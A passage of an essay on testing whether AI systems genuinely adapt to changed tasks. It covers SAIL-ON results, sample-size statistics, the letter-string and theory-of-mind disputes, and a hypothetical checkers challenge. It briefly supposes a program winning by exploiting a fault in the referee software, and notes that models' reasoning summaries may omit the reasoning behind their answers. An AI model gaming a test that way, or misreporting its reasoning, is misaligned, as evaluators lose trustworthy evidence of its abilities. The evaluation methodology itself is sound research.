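| Round wooden blocks repel each other and attract other objects | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 7% | 9% | 45% |
| A storm starts when the first bird dies | 27% | 21% | 21% |

NAPPING passed 79% of the tasks with the new colour, but the frozen copy passed 65%, so most of NAPPING's score came from skill it already had. With the fan, NAPPING passed 73% and the frozen copy only 6%, so nearly all of NAPPING's score came from adapting. After the storm, neither learning version did better than the frozen one.

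The differences for the fan and the magnetic blocks are too large to be due to chance, although the margins of error reach 16 points. However, Gamage and colleagues told these agents when the change began, so they had an easier job than SAIL-ON's agents usually did. The learners were also slow. With NAPPING, DQN eventually did better than people on the magnetic blocks, but it was still behind them after four tasks, which was all that people were given.

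Some hand-written programs had to detect the changes without being told. The best correctly detected a change in about 45% of trials on average, compared with 96% for people, who usually noticed at the first altered task. A program that shot at random, but monitored its pass rate for changes as the others did, managed about 28%, so part of the 45% may be luck.

### What the participants concluded

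Holder and colleagues found that how well an agent performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents coped without adapting because their methods didn't rely on what had changed. Teams also built agents that could describe a change, but this ability did not significantly help the agents adapt.

These findings don't fit well with a scale that Mayank Kejriwal, who helped to build the Monopoly test, and his co-authors proposed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. According to Julia Cohen's summary in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, an article from Kejriwal's institute, a system with "weak" open-world learning can detect an unexpected event, a "semi-strong" one can also characterise it, and a "strong" one can adapt to it in real time. The scale is a reasonable list of abilities, but an agent can do well after a change without being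 able to detect or characterise it. A signal is therefore optional in the checkers challenge, since the program will receive Ruth's rules anyway and noticing the change is no achievement.

Kejriwal's main recommendation, which Cohen quotes, is that "the people who are building the AI should not be evaluating the AI". He wants blind evaluations like those in medical trials, and would like funding agencies to require them.

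Holder and colleagues agree that the separation is essential, but report that hidden changes make the results hard for other scientists to verify. The Monopoly paper has this problem. The checkers organisers can avoid it by publishing every game after the test, as they have already committed to do through their hashes, though they then can't reuse those games.

SAIL-ON also found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a change would be, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. Among the representation changes in the Monopoly table, the agent did best on those labelled hard. Results from many changes are therefore more useful than results from a few that someone has judged difficult.

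### How much twenty variations can show

Suppose the organisers collect several hundred variations from many challengers and draw 20 at random, and the program passes 18. The best estimate is that it would pass 90% of the whole collection, but 20 is a small sample. If the true figure were only 68%, the program would still pass 18 or more about one time in 40. If it were just under 99%, the program would pass 18 or fewer about as often. Statisticians call the range from 68% to 99% a 95% confidence interval, because a range calculated this way includes the true figure at least 95% of the time.

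A program with a perfect score may also still fail on other variations. One that fails 14% of all the variations has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. After 20 straight passes, the organisers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 straight passes.

Playing more games of each variation doesn't solve this problem, because even a thousand games on the cylinder would test only one variation. More games are still useful for measuring how well the program plays Ruth's game. If it wins 12 of 20 test games against the club players, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the organisers can't be confident that it is the better player.

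The interval also applies only to the collection the organisers drew from. If every challenger wrote a small change to the board, a 90% pass rate is little evidence of how the system would handle changes to the goal. The organisers should publish the whole collection, or at least a count of each kind of change in it.

### Twenty variations from four people

The calculation assumed that the results were independent, meaning that a failure on one variation doesn't make a failure on another more likely. This assumption is unlikely to hold if Ruth, Piotr, Hana and Joel write five variations each, because each person tends to repeat the same kinds of change.

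Suppose the correlation between results on variations by the same challenger is 0.5, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always pass or fail together. If a program fails 10% of variations overall, failing one of Ruth's games then raises its chance of failing another of hers from 10% to 55%.

To find out how many independent variations the 20 are worth, statisticians divide by

1 + (number per challenger − 1) × correlation.

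The variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, times what it would be if the results were independent, because each result counts 1 for itself and 0.5 for each of the four others from the same person. The 20 variations therefore give as much information as 20 ÷ 3, or about seven, independent ones.

The uncertainty is greater with only seven results. Six passes out of seven, the closest possible result to 90%, gives a 95% interval from 42% to more than 99%. Even seven passes out of seven would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 35%.

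Asking the same four people for more games would help little. Ten from each would make 40 variations, but they would count as only about 7.3 independent ones, and no number of games from these four could count as more than eight. Adding four challengers with five games each would raise the figure from about 7 to about 13. The organisers do best with one variation from each of 20 people, as long as those people haven't all had the same idea.

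The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and four challengers are too few to estimate the real one. The organisers should at least report the results by challenger. Two failures on Ruth's challenges point to a weakness with edges, while one failure on Ruth's and one on Joel's may have nothing in common.

### Random samples and searches for failures

Joel's ten attempts on a copy of the program had a good chance of turning up a failure. With more challengers, finding one becomes almost certain, even if failures are rarer. If 5% of possible variations defeat the program and 60 challengers each try one independently, the chance that all 60 games go well is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one failure is about 95%.

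Selective reporting can also make a program look better than it is. A program that passes 80% of variations in the long run has about a 21% chance of passing at least 18 out of 20. If the company runs three such tests and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published result is at least that good rises to about 50%. The organisers can prevent this by registering each test publicly before it starts and publishing every result, including those from tests stopped early.

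For a random sample, the organisers should report the pass rate with its 95% interval, widened to account for multiple variations from the same person. They should also report the scores on first contact and after practice, for both the system and its frozen copy, because the system could pass using only skills it already had.

When challengers deliberately search for failures, the organisers should report a list of the playable games on which the program failed instead of a pass rate, along with the number of attempts and how much access the challengers had. The most useful single result is the smallest change that made the program fail. If there were no failures, the organisers should report how hard the challengers looked.

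## Interpreting failures and passes

Suppose the program loses most of its games on Ruth's cylinder. The company says the program has learned the new game but misreads the joined edges. Ruth says it never understood checkers very well. The score fits both explanations, so somebody has to think of another test for which they predict different results.

Researchers did this for several years while arguing about language models and letter puzzles. Their experiments show how much a failure can prove and where more experiments stop helping.

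### The letter-string dispute

In a typical letter-string analogy, abcd becomes abce and the solver has to work out what ijkl becomes. Most people say ijkm. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with 57 university students on such problems. The problems involved six kinds of change, including adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters that are out of order. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems without training on them.

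The result showed that GPT-3 was good at these puzzles, but the puzzles may not have been new to it. Several websites discuss letter strings, and Webb and colleagues acknowledged to their reviewers that GPT-3 might have trained on some.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the puzzles by giving the solver a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b and by making the letter changes skip a letter. For example, when xylk becomes xylb, the last letter moves two places, from k past w to b. GPT-3 got under 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem. It did about as well as before on the other two, which only require removing or rearranging letters already in the string.

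Webb had expected people to find the new problems much harder too. Hodel and West therefore tested 121 students, who did about as well on them as on problems using the ordinary alphabet. That answered the objection that the variation was too hard. Hodel and West also suggested that GPT-3 had relied on similar puzzles in its training data, which went further than their evidence. They had shown that its skill didn't carry over to the changed problems, but a strange alphabet could cause failures for other reasons.

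Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how much they changed the alphabet. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or used symbols instead of letters, and tested three GPT models and about 260 people. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The new alphabets, especially the symbols, lowered the models' scores but hardly affected people's. On harder problems, such as those in which the second string runs backwards, people did badly too and the gap narrowed.

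Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could follow a made-up alphabet. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly and nearly always named the previous one correctly, so it evidently had not just ignored the new order.

Webb and colleagues argued instead that these problems require a model to work out each letter's position in the made-up alphabet, and that language models failed because they were bad at counting. If counting was the only difficulty, a model with a reliable way to count should succeed. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often wrote code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and it solved 70 of 120 problems, about as well as people did.

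In that comparison, GPT-4 without code had to answer at once, while the version with code could also reason at length, so the reasoning might have caused the improvement. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) tested this possibility in the published version of the paper. GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right. Letting it reason step by step helped somewhat but left it well below people. The version with code got 22.5% when told not to run any, so the improvement came from running code.

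Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise. They wrote that a solver needs to know only what it means for one letter to follow another, not that b is the sixth letter of the made-up alphabet. Mitchell had helped develop letter-string puzzles decades earlier, and she and Douglas Hofstadter had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them.

GPT-4's perfect score on the next-letter check seems to support Lewis and Mitchell. But when Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 two letters at most two places apart, it gave the correct distance between them only 10.8% of the time. Both findings could be right, because solving a puzzle requires the model to work out how two letters are related, which may be harder than naming the next letter on request.

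Lewis and Mitchell had also found a failure that counting doesn't obviously explain. Webb and colleagues had invented "digit matrices", three-by-three grids of numbers in which the solver works out the missing entry, which was always in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing entry and, in a separate test, replaced the digits with symbols.

| Version of the grid | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
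|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Missing entry in a random place | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |

GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine tries, so it had understood the format. It may still have failed because it lacked a skill other than the one being tested. Language models write from beginning to end, and in the original grids the answer belongs at the end of the text, where the model would write next anyway.

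Wrong answers were also hard to interpret, because some were sensible answers to an ambiguous question. Suppose that, in the made-up alphabet, xklyw becomes xylkw. The letters are now in order, but the second and fourth have also swapped places. A solver given hrqaj could therefore sort the letters to get jrqah or swap the second and fourth to get haqrj. Webb and colleagues counted only the sorted string as correct. In their 2024 version, 23 of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code followed some valid rule of this kind, and people's errors had shown a similar pattern.

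By the end, the two sides agreed about most of the data. GPT-4 did badly on made-up alphabets by itself and much better with code. The two sides still disagreed about whether keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy. Running more tests could not settle that, because it depends on what the original claim meant. Webb and colleagues made their claim in 2022 about GPT-3, which had no code to run. The later success supports a different claim, that GPT-4 can reason by analogy when code does the counting.

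Repeating the original test couldn't have settled it either. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the original materials to an open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the effects that Webb and colleagues had reported on the digit matrices. This shows that the result wasn't peculiar to GPT-3, but not how well the skill survives a change.

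### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone raises the general question of whether a machine that behaves differently from a person lacks the underlying ability or whether something superficial got in the way. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what the system does with it on a particular occasion.

A test result can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. It criticizes language model researchers for almost always using the distinction between performance and ability to question successes, and hardly ever to question failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that comparisons between people and models are often uneven,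 because people get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

A company could misuse this kind of excuse to explain away any failure. *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it tries, under suitable conditions. A company can always say that the conditions weren't suitable. An excuse deserves more attention if it predicts a result that nobody has seen yet. Webb and colleagues' excuse did, since it implied that a model with code would succeed, which the experiment could have disproved.

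The checkers organisers can test the company's excuse in the same way. They show the program twenty positions on Ruth's board and ask it to list the legal moves. If it gets them all right, it isn't misreading the edges, and the excuse fails. If it leaves out the moves across the edge, the organisers replay the match and give it a list of legal moves each turn. They should also provide such lists in some games of ordinary checkers, to see whether the lists improve the program's play in general.

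If the program now wins on the cylinder but plays ordinary checkers no better than before, the company was right about the cause. The original loss still counts as a test result for the product, because a customer would have received the version that misreads edges.

### Popcorn, chocolate and base 9

A similar argument took place over theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. In a standard test for children, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A child who understands that people can be wrong will say Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

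Michal Kosinski gave tests like this to language models in 2023. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability, and Kosinski judged that the best models did as well as nine-year-olds. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes his controversial conclusion that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tests don't measure it in people.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on slightly changed versions of the stories. The model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% even when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself.

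Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh many passes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and say that it has mastered 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the small ones. The argument is good when the failure is reliable and bears on the claimed ability. But one of the failures in the first version of Ullman's paper depended on a typing slip. On one question, GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate when there were two spaces before "Sam finds the bag" and popcorn when there was one. Ullman corrected the paper, and the other failures remained.

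Later work suggested that some failures had little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. Meanwhile, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski had extended his own study with 40 new stories written by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

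Newer models do better on some, but not all, of Ullman's changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles, in case the models had trained on the published ones. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason at length before answering. The models mostly passed when a character couldn't read the label, or when a friend had told the character the truth. When an object moved between two see-through containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none. When the object sat on top of a container instead of inside it, all four scored zero.

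In one of those stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues point out that the flower is in plain view and suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the room.

With only two stories for each change, small differences between the models mean nothing, but four models failed both stories, which is a consistent pattern. De Haan and colleagues didn't try the stories on people, some of whom might also say that Adu would go to the chest first. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may be out of date.

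In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on a wider range of tasks with changed rules, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42. The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules but worse than under the usual ones. They concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules.

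That conclusion is also about old models. Today a model can run a line of code to add in base 9, and the leading models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules of each game. Changing a rule is still a good way to make a variation, but the failures of 2023 no longer predict how a leading model will handle it.

### What could explain a pass

Suppose instead that, after its 50 practice games, the program beats the club players on Ruth's board often enough to rule out luck. It may have trained on a close relative of her game. It may have combined things it already knew, such as ordinary checkers and some other game on a cylinder. It may have won in a way nobody intended, such as by exploiting a fault in the referee software. Or it may have learned the game from the practice games.

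The company's records can help show whether a system trained on a closely related task, and so can further variations on the challenge. GPT-4's training data ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their puzzles, so GPT-4 could have seen them. Webb and colleagues tested this by making up another alphabet. GPT-4 with code did about equally well with both alphabets, so it probably hadn't memorised the published answers. It may still have trained on other letter puzzles. To test for that, challengers have to change more than the alphabet, just as Ruth would have to do more than join the top and bottom of the board instead of the sides.

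The more general worry is that a model may piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval, and Melanie Mitchell explains it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

Approximate retrieval is hard to distinguish from combining known parts, which people do all the time. One objection to the result with code is that GPT-4 turned the strange letters into ordinary numbers and then solved a familiar kind of problem. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by finding a way to treat them as familiar ones. That seems right, provided the system finds the way itself. If the checkers program finds that it can apply its stored knowledge of another cylindrical game, it deserves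 credit for a useful discovery.

Passing a single combination, such as Joel's goal on Ruth's board, isn't enough to show that a program can combine parts. If the program passes only the pair of changes that resembles a published game, that pair was probably in its training data.

The classic case of an unintended route is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission decided in 1904 that the horse's abilities were real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in people's expressions. More sums under the old conditions would not have distinguished a horse that could add from one that could read faces. Pfungst succeeded because he chose conditions under which the two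 would behave differently.

A system's explanation of its answer can help testers decide what to vary. Mitchell's group gave simple grid puzzles to several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. When the grid was right, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time for the models and about 90% for people. In the other cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but missed the idea the puzzle was about. Someone who scored only the grids would have overestimated how often the models had grasped that idea.

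But such accounts aren't fully reliable. De Haan and colleagues note that models don't always write down the reasoning that produced their answer, and that companies may show only a summary. In their early trials, GPT-5's summaries left out most of the reasoning. A stated rule is therefore best treated as a guess about how the system works. The challengers can check that guess with a puzzle where the stated rule and the intended one give different answers.

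Researchers can also look inside an open model. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) reports three sets of components that work in sequence in language models. The first turns the items in a problem into abstract variables based on how the items are related, the second predicts the next variable in the pattern, and the third looks up the item that variable stands for. This is some evidence that a model can do more than match a problem to the most similar example in its training data, but it doesn't prove that a model used these components on a given test.

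If a system learns during the test, its results should improve over the games in a way that a frozen copy's don't. Its predictions should also improve. Before each of the system's moves, the organisers could ask it where the opponent's pieces will be able to go next. If it ignores moves across the edge in the first few games and predicts them correctly by the twentieth, it has learned something about the board as well as winning more often.

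Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend building a case from several kinds of evidence, as researchers on animals and children do. They wanted Kosinski to test more alternative explanations in his study, such as learned associations. They also mention Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal research that favors explanations based on simpler abilities, though they accept that it may lack justification. In a challenge, it makes more sense to test the simple explanation than to assume it.

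### Are critics moving the goalposts?

After a system passes a test, its critics often propose another. Some people see this as moving the goalposts, because the critics had said that a machine couldn't pass the first one. If the critics would never accept any result, their claim can't be tested.

Critics reply that a test becomes less informative once developers can train for it, as they may have done with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. On this view, new tests are needed because the old ones no longer measure what people wanted them to measure.

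Both complaints can be fair, depending on whether the new test concerns the same claim. Mitchell describes a long argument in psychology that illustrates this. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top after being helped. When they changed which scenes included the bouncing, the infants' preference changed to match. The original study's first author criticised that experiment in 2015, and in 2024 a repeat of the original study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. The group that changed the bouncing hadn't moved the goalposts, because they were still testing whether infants prefer helpers.

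The nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 support the claim that the leading models can work out small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in no more moves than people need. Anyone who said otherwise in early 2026 should now accept this. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also reports that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves, which looks more like working out a game than recalling one.

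The models may do so well on ARC-AGI-3 because their developers trained them on large numbers of similar games. Outsiders can't see the training data, so the obvious check is to test the models on games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 in both format and content, written by people with no connection to it. If the models did badly on the new games, while people found them no harder, the claim about the models' ability would apply only to games like ARC-AGI-3.

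The ARC Prize Foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 to test a different ability, invention. A model could be very good at discovering rules that somebody else has made and poor at inventing anything, so failure on ARC-AGI-4 would not invalidate success on ARC-AGI-3. A critic who treated that failure as proof that the models had never been able to learn new games would be changing the standard after the models had met it.

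The foundation openly replaces its tests. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between present AI and a system that could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means each new version starts with tasks that current models find hard. A low first score on the newest version therefore doesn't mean that AI has stopped improving.

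Developers can also change what is being tested, by answering each failure with a new model or tool. Ullman compares the tester's work to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth had to fill a basin with holes in it. By the time a tester has shown that one system lacks an ability, someone is claiming that ability for the next one. The new system may have it, but the earlier claim was still wrong.

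The checkers organisers can ask both sides to commit beforehand to how they will interpret the results. The company has already stated in writing what would count against its claim. Joel could write that if, after 50 practice games, the program wins most of its games with the goal reversed, he will accept that it can adapt to a new goal in checkers. He could still doubt that it could learn to fill in tax forms, and propose a test of that, but he could no longer claim that it can only play for the usual goal.

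### From results to conclusions

The table applies only if people can play the variation, the organisers have ruled out luck, and nobody helped the system beyond what the rules allowed.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The system fails, and also fails a check of whether it can read the task. | The cause is unknown until someone fixes the reading problem and repeats the test. The product failed as supplied. |
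| It fails, but passes with help on one side skill that the claim doesn't cover. | It lacked the side skill. The claim survives for the system with that help. |
| It can read the task and still fails with that help. | This is good evidence against the claim, at least for changes of this size. |
| It passes the original and fails a small change that people hardly notice. | Its skill depended on a feature of the original task. |
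| It passes at once, and so does a copy with learning switched off. | Its existing skill covers the variation. The test shows nothing about learning. |
| It starts badly and improves, while the frozen copy doesn't. | It learned the variation during the test. |
| It passes each change separately but not two together. | It can handle the parts but has trouble combining them. |
| It gives right answers but states the wrong rule. | It may be using an unintended route. The next variation should make the two rules give different answers. |
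| It passes one kind of variation and fails equally easy ones of another kind. | It can handle the first kind, perhaps because of training. The broader claim fails. |
| It passes many kinds of variation that neither its developers nor its training data provided for. | This is strong evidence of developer-aware generalisation across the range that the challengers covered. |
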